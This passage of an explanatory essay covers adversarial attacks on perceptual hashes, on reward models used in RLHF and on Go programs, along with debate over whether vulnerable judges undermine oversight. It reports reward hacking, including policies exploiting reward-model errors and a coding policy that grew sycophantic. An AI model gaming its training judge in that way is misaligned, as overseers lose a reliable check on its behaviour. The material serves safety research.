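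An attacker can find nearly identical pictures with different hashes without using a gradient. The attacker starts with two pictures whose hashes differ and hashes the picture halfway between them. The midpoint's hash must differ from that of at least one of the original pictures, so the attacker keeps that pair and repeats. Twenty repetitions bring the two pictures about a million times closer together. This is a problem for NeuralHash because its hashes change very close to ordinary photographs, not only where pictures begin to look different.

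Training can move these boundaries further away. In *CERTPHASH*, Yang, Liu and colleagues adapted certified training to perceptual hashing. For changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, their system's guaranteed rates of resistance were 100% for evasion (an altered copy that no longer matches) and 95% for collisions. They say the two goals conflict because the hash must stay the same when a picture changes slightly but differ between different pictures.

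The guarantee against collisions may matter less in practice, because an attacker who wants to frame someone needs only a picture that looks innocent, which doesn't have to be within 8/255 of a particular original. In Struppek and colleagues' forced collisions, the largest change in each image averaged about 40/255.

*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) strengthens existing hashes without retraining them. The method compares many noisy copies of two pictures and takes a majority vote, as in randomised smoothing. It also alters each picture invisibly before publication, so that later copies are harder to modify enough to avoid a match. Across eight hashes, the defence cut the average success rate of evasion attacks from 98.6% to 11.8%, even when the attacker knew both the model and the defence.

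This protection is guaranteed only for changes with a Euclidean length of up to about 0.3, and Sun and colleagues did not test attacks that aim for a collision. Changing a picture before publication also requires the defender to have access to it first, which is impossible for abusive images already circulating.

### Property-preserving hash functions

Similar inputs can have different hashes as long as there is a reliable way to compare the hashes. Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan (2019) made this a cryptographic goal in *Adversarially Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions*. A property-preserving hash function compresses inputs x and y into short hashes h(x) and h(y), and a public procedure uses only the hashes to decide whether x and y have some property, such as differing in few bits. The function is robust if no efficient attacker who knows h can find inputs for which the answer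 is wrong. If the property is "x equals y", robustness is ordinary collision resistance.

Locality-sensitive hashing has a weaker guarantee, which is that its answers are usually right for inputs chosen without knowing h. For example, a hash that multiplies the input by a compressing matrix can estimate how many bits differ between two inputs, but an attacker who knows the matrix can solve linear equations to find two very different inputs with the same hash.

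The first construction by Boyle and colleagues avoids this attack by using a collision-resistant function such as SHA-256:

1. Fix many overlapping groups of input positions.
2. For each group, hash the bits at those positions with the collision-resistant function.
3. To compare two inputs, count the groups on which their hashes disagree.

If two inputs differ in only a few bits, most groups contain none of the differences, so most group hashes agree. If they differ in more bits, more groups contain differences. The groups must be arranged so that an attacker cannot concentrate the differences in a few of them.

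For example, a four-megapixel colour photograph has about 100 million bits. Suppose each bit position belongs to 20 of 100,000 groups. Photographs that differ in at most 100 bits then differ in at most 2,000 groups. If the groups are well chosen, photographs that differ in 200 or more bits differ in at least 2,400 groups, and an attacker could hide these differences only by finding SHA-256 collisions. Photographs that differ in 101 to 199 bits may be classified as either close or far apart. The full hash is 25.6 million bits long, about a quarter of the photograph's size.

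Some properties rule out compression. Suppose a hash could reveal which of two numbers is larger. Anyone who had h(x) could hash numbers of their own choice, compare each with h(x), and find x by binary search. The hash would therefore contain all the information in x and could not be shorter than x. Boyle and colleagues also proved that robustness needs cryptographic assumptions for essentially any non-trivial property.

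### Exact thresholds and other distances

Later work removed the uncertain range. *Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions for Hamming Distance and More* (2021) used a new cryptographic assumption to build the first robust hash that decides exactly whether two inputs differ in at most t bits, according to Holmgren, Liu and colleagues in *Nearly Optimal Property Preserving Hashing*. *Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions* (Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin, 2021) achieved the same with a standard assumption about lattices.

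Holmgren and colleagues then showed that any collision-resistant hash function is enough. They also proved that, for n input bits and a threshold of t, such a hash needs at least t × log₂(n/t) bits, which is about 2,000 when n is 100 million and t is 100. Their most compact robust version comes close to this limit but needs a collision-resistant function with extra algebraic structure.

Each of its hashes has two parts. The first is linear and lets the comparison procedure compute a short list of possible differences of at most t bits. The second uses the collision-resistant function to check whether any of them is the real difference. An attacker can defeat the first part by solving equations, but would have to find a collision to defeat the second.

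*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) applies a slightly weaker kind of hash to watermarking text. For images, the number of differing bits is a poor measure of similarity, since slightly brightening a photograph can change millions of bits. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (2025) comes closer to what images need, with a hash for the total size of the changes that is meant to counter adversarial inputs. But it measures changes in only one direction and is robust against only one kind of error. The paper leaves a robust hash for Euclidean distance as an open problem.

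Holmgren and colleagues mention another common approach, translating a complex object into a list of yes-or-no features and comparing the lists. If a neural network extracts the features, the guarantee covers only the steps after extraction. An attacker can alter a picture so that the network extracts the wrong features, as Struppek and colleagues did with NeuralHash. Even a perfect comparison of those features would then give the wrong answer about the pictures.

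## What happens when another AI is trained against a learned judge?

Language-model training can produce attacks like those described so far without anyone intending to fool a model. Developers often train one model, the judge, to predict which answers people prefer, and then train a second model to get high scores from it. If the judge gives high scores to some bad answers, the second model tends to learn to produce them. Researchers call this reward hacking. It worries people who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, because many of their plans rely on learned judges.

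### How developers train and use a reward model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model, typically a language model that outputs a number instead of text, learns from these choices. If people prefer answer A to answer B, the loss is

```
−log σ( score of A − score of B )        σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
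```

The function σ turns the difference in scores into a predicted probability that people prefer A. Equal scores give a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69, while a score 2 points higher for A gives a probability of 88% and a loss of 0.13. Gradient descent adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce this loss.

The second model, called the policy, then writes answers to many prompts. The reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more probable. The program usually also subtracts a penalty from the score based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's answers have moved from its original ones.

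All of this needs only the reward model's scores, not its input gradient, so gradient masking would not prevent reward hacking. Scores are also enough for query attacks on classifiers.

### A judge that scores like a hash

If a reward model's scores were as unpredictable as SHA-256 outputs, changing one word of an answer would give it an unrelated score. High-scoring answers to different prompts would have nothing in common, so the policy could not learn from them what to write for a new prompt. It could still generate many answers to one prompt and keep the one with the highest score. The best of 1,000 random scores is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.9. But that answer would be no better than the others, because the scores would have nothing to do with quality. Gradient descent also could not have trained such a reward model, for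 the same reason that it cannot learn parities.

This argument is an inference from how the training works, not an experimental result. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyses a related case in which the true quality of each answer is an independent random draw. Comparing two answers then gives no information about a third, so a policy can beat the average only by choosing answers that people have already compared. Some improvement is possible without any pattern to learn, but it is very slow, because the best possible gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

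### When higher scores mean worse answers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimising against real reward models. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. As they optimised against a proxy, its score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

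This happened with reinforcement learning and also with best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these formulas:

```
best-of-n:                d (α − β d)
reinforcement learning:   d (α − β log d)
```

The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and larger reward models had a smaller β. Under the first formula, the gold score returns to its starting level at twice the distance at which it peaks. For example, if the best of 32 answers gave the highest gold score, the best of about 59,000 would be no better than an answer picked at random. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

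The KL penalty did not help much. It had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although this result may depend on the training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may give high scores to answers that are far too long. Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and the quality and noise follow bell curves with the same variance. Selecting for a high score then raises the quality by half as much as the score, so the quality never declines.

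If a reward model overrates long answers, a policy can learn to write them because the error follows a pattern. If the reward model's only errors were hash-like, they would act like random noise, slowing the policy's improvement without reversing it. This too is an inference, and it assumes that the errors are never extremely large and that the rest of the score tracks quality smoothly enough to train on.

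### Training reward models on their own errors

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, applied adversarial training to reward models. There is no perturbation budget here, because any bad answer with a high score counts as an error. Their method, Adv-RM, works as follows:

1. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking policy to write answers that the target reward model scores above average but a second reward model scores very low.
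2. A filter keeps the answers on which the two models disagree unusually strongly.
3. Each of these becomes the rejected answer in a new training pair, with an ordinary answer as the preferred one.
4. About 1,000 such pairs join the human data, and a new reward model trains on all of it from scratch.

The attack worked on three leading reward models. It counted as a success if the reward model scored the attacking answer higher but human judges preferred the other one.

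| Reward model | Adv-RM | Policy trained too long against the reward model | Replacing words with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 18% | 18% |

The models made crude errors. The first gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the second to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Checking the scores with another language model is not a reliable fix. When Llama 405B judged the attacks on the 70-billion-weight model, it counted only 24% as successes, possibly because the attacks also worked on it.

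After two rounds of this training, the attack stopped working. Policies trained against the new reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary RLHF. In the experiments with a gold reward model, the best quality they reached was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that quality declined later. The process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. The method also misses any error that both reward models share.

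Newer work reports similar gains. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that policies trained against adversarially trained reward models drifted less from their starting point, and that a language-model judge preferred their answers. Raising the strength of the adversarial training from medium to high did not significantly change those preferences. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs of good and hacked answers and found severe failures on some kinds of hacking. Its repair removes the part of the reward model's final layer that responds to features linked to hacking, and requires no retraining.

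In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to exploit a reward model and another to detect the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. A policy that had learned to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, though it wasn't rewarded for sycophancy. A detector trained in one area also helped suppress exploits in others.

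### Go programs that lose to weak players

Even if defensive training stops one attack, a newly trained attacker may find other errors. The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than people. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes training an opponent solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent was trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won over 97% of games against a version that searched enough to be superhuman, although it loses to amateurs. It usually wins by getting KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe, and then capturing the group.

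Go should be a favourable case for defenders because the rules limit what an attacker can do and training already consists of playing against an opponent. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against newly trained attackers that could query the defender's network but not use its gradients. The Go program KataGo is superhuman from about 64 "visits", a measure of how much it searches before each move.

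| Defended program | Visits per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, trained by its developers on ring positions (December 2023) | 512 | 91% |
| The same with further training (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A new program built on a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

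In the nine-round experiment, each version of KataGo learned to beat nearly all the attacks it had trained against. An attacker trained with less than 5% as much computation as the defender then won 81% of games. It used another version of the ring attack, and people find all these versions about equally easy to counter. The training did provide some protection. With KataGo using 4,096 visits, the same attacker won only 4% of games, while the original attacker had won 97% against an undefended KataGo.

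Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, so training on a large enough collection of attacks might be a sufficient defense. But that collection is hard to produce. In their experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

The weakness still seems to exist. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report from August, quotes the Go champion Ke Jie as saying that people can now beat the best programs by deliberately playing badly, as the weak attacking programs do. He says this works even when the program starts with a nine-stone advantage. The report gives no game records or win rates.

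### Can more training remove the errors?

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes a 2018 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano about searches of this kind. Yudkowsky expected that when people tried to build general AI, a powerful intelligence would still be able to find errors in learned models. Christiano expected adversarial training to remove those errors if the network and its data were large enough. Yudkowsky also doubted that a stronger learning method would be a safe alternative to gradient descent. He considered gradient descent neutral, but thought a method powerful enough to reproduce human judgement exactly from labelled examples might have aims of its own.

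The Go results fit Yudkowsky's prediction so far, since even modest searches found errors in superhuman programs that had received defensive training. They do not refute Christiano, whose guess was about small changes to natural images. Image models have kept getting more robust with larger networks and more data, as Christiano's view suggests, but the best are still far from fully robust.

A commenter on Davis's essay explained why success with images might not extend to judges of AI behaviour. In adversarial training, the trainer needs to know which changes an attacker can make and what the correct label is afterwards. With photographs, the trainer can assume that a tiny change leaves the correct label the same. There is no such rule for a judge that decides whether a situation is good for people, and a very capable AI might try almost anything. Asking people for each label would be slow,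 and people may make exploitable errors too.

### Is it enough for people to keep correcting the judge?

Gleave and McLean (2023), in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, argue that vulnerable judges undermine many alignment plans. They distinguish the main system, which acts in the world, from the helper models that train or check it. The danger depends on whether the main system can exploit a helper and has an incentive to. They rate the risk as high for RLHF and scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate work too complex to judge alone. In both cases, training directly rewards the main system for exploiting the helper.

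They rate imitation learning as less risky because it trains a system to copy demonstrations instead of maximising a score, but it reaches only about human performance. Tools that check a finished system are also less exposed, but if developers adjust the training and retry whenever a check fails, they start to select for systems that fool the check.

Gleave and McLean gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI arrives, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. Their standard for "solve" was only that nobody could in practice exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe.

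One commenter replied that RLHF does not need a robust reward model if people keep providing new comparisons. When the policy starts to exploit an error, people see the bad answers in the next comparisons, and the updated reward model learns to score them lower. The reward model has to be right only about answers the current policy tends to give. On this view, poor robustness is just poor sample efficiency, so training needs more human comparisons. The commenter expected sample efficiency to keep improving as models grow. People would still have to recognise bad answers.

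Gleave largely accepted this for ordinary RLHF but thought the number of comparisons could be enormous. It might grow in proportion to the task's difficulty if each correction generalises well, but exponentially if people have to correct most errors individually. Deliberate adversarial training still leaves models vulnerable, and Gleave saw no reason why the accidental adversarial training in RLHF would do better. Correction also fails when answers are too complex for people to judge, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

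They also disagreed about how much harm temporary errors do. Gleave worried that rewarding bad behaviour even for a while could strengthen some part of the policy that works against people's interests. Later corrections might then teach that part to hide instead of removing it. The commenter expected such errors to be mostly harmless and thought companies would fix them for commercial reasons.

Later measurements suggest that the benefit of extra human data grows slowly. Aouad and colleagues tested their square-root formula using a gold reward model with 70 billion weights and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. By that formula, increasing the comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the largest achievable gain by only about 25%. This does not settle the dispute, because all the comparisons used answers from the starting policy, while the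 commenter assumed new answers from the current policy.

Gao and colleagues estimated the effect of updating the reward model repeatedly. If the policy covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is higher by β d log k under their formula, so going from one round to ten helps as much as going from ten to a hundred. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which they did not test.

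The commenter also pointed to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Gleave suspected that this would only hide the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) supports that suspicion. It found overoptimisation in DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats reward hacking as a structural instability of training against any stand-in for human judgement.

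Gleave doubted that anyone would fully solve robustness and preferred training schemes that need less of it. One scheme Gleave suggested would return the policy to an earlier checkpoint whenever people correct the reward model, then repeat the training from there until they approve of the result. The final policy would then contain nothing learned from the reward model errors people caught. This would take more human data than ordinary RLHF, and Gleave proposed using the extra data needed to measure how much the lack of robustness matters.
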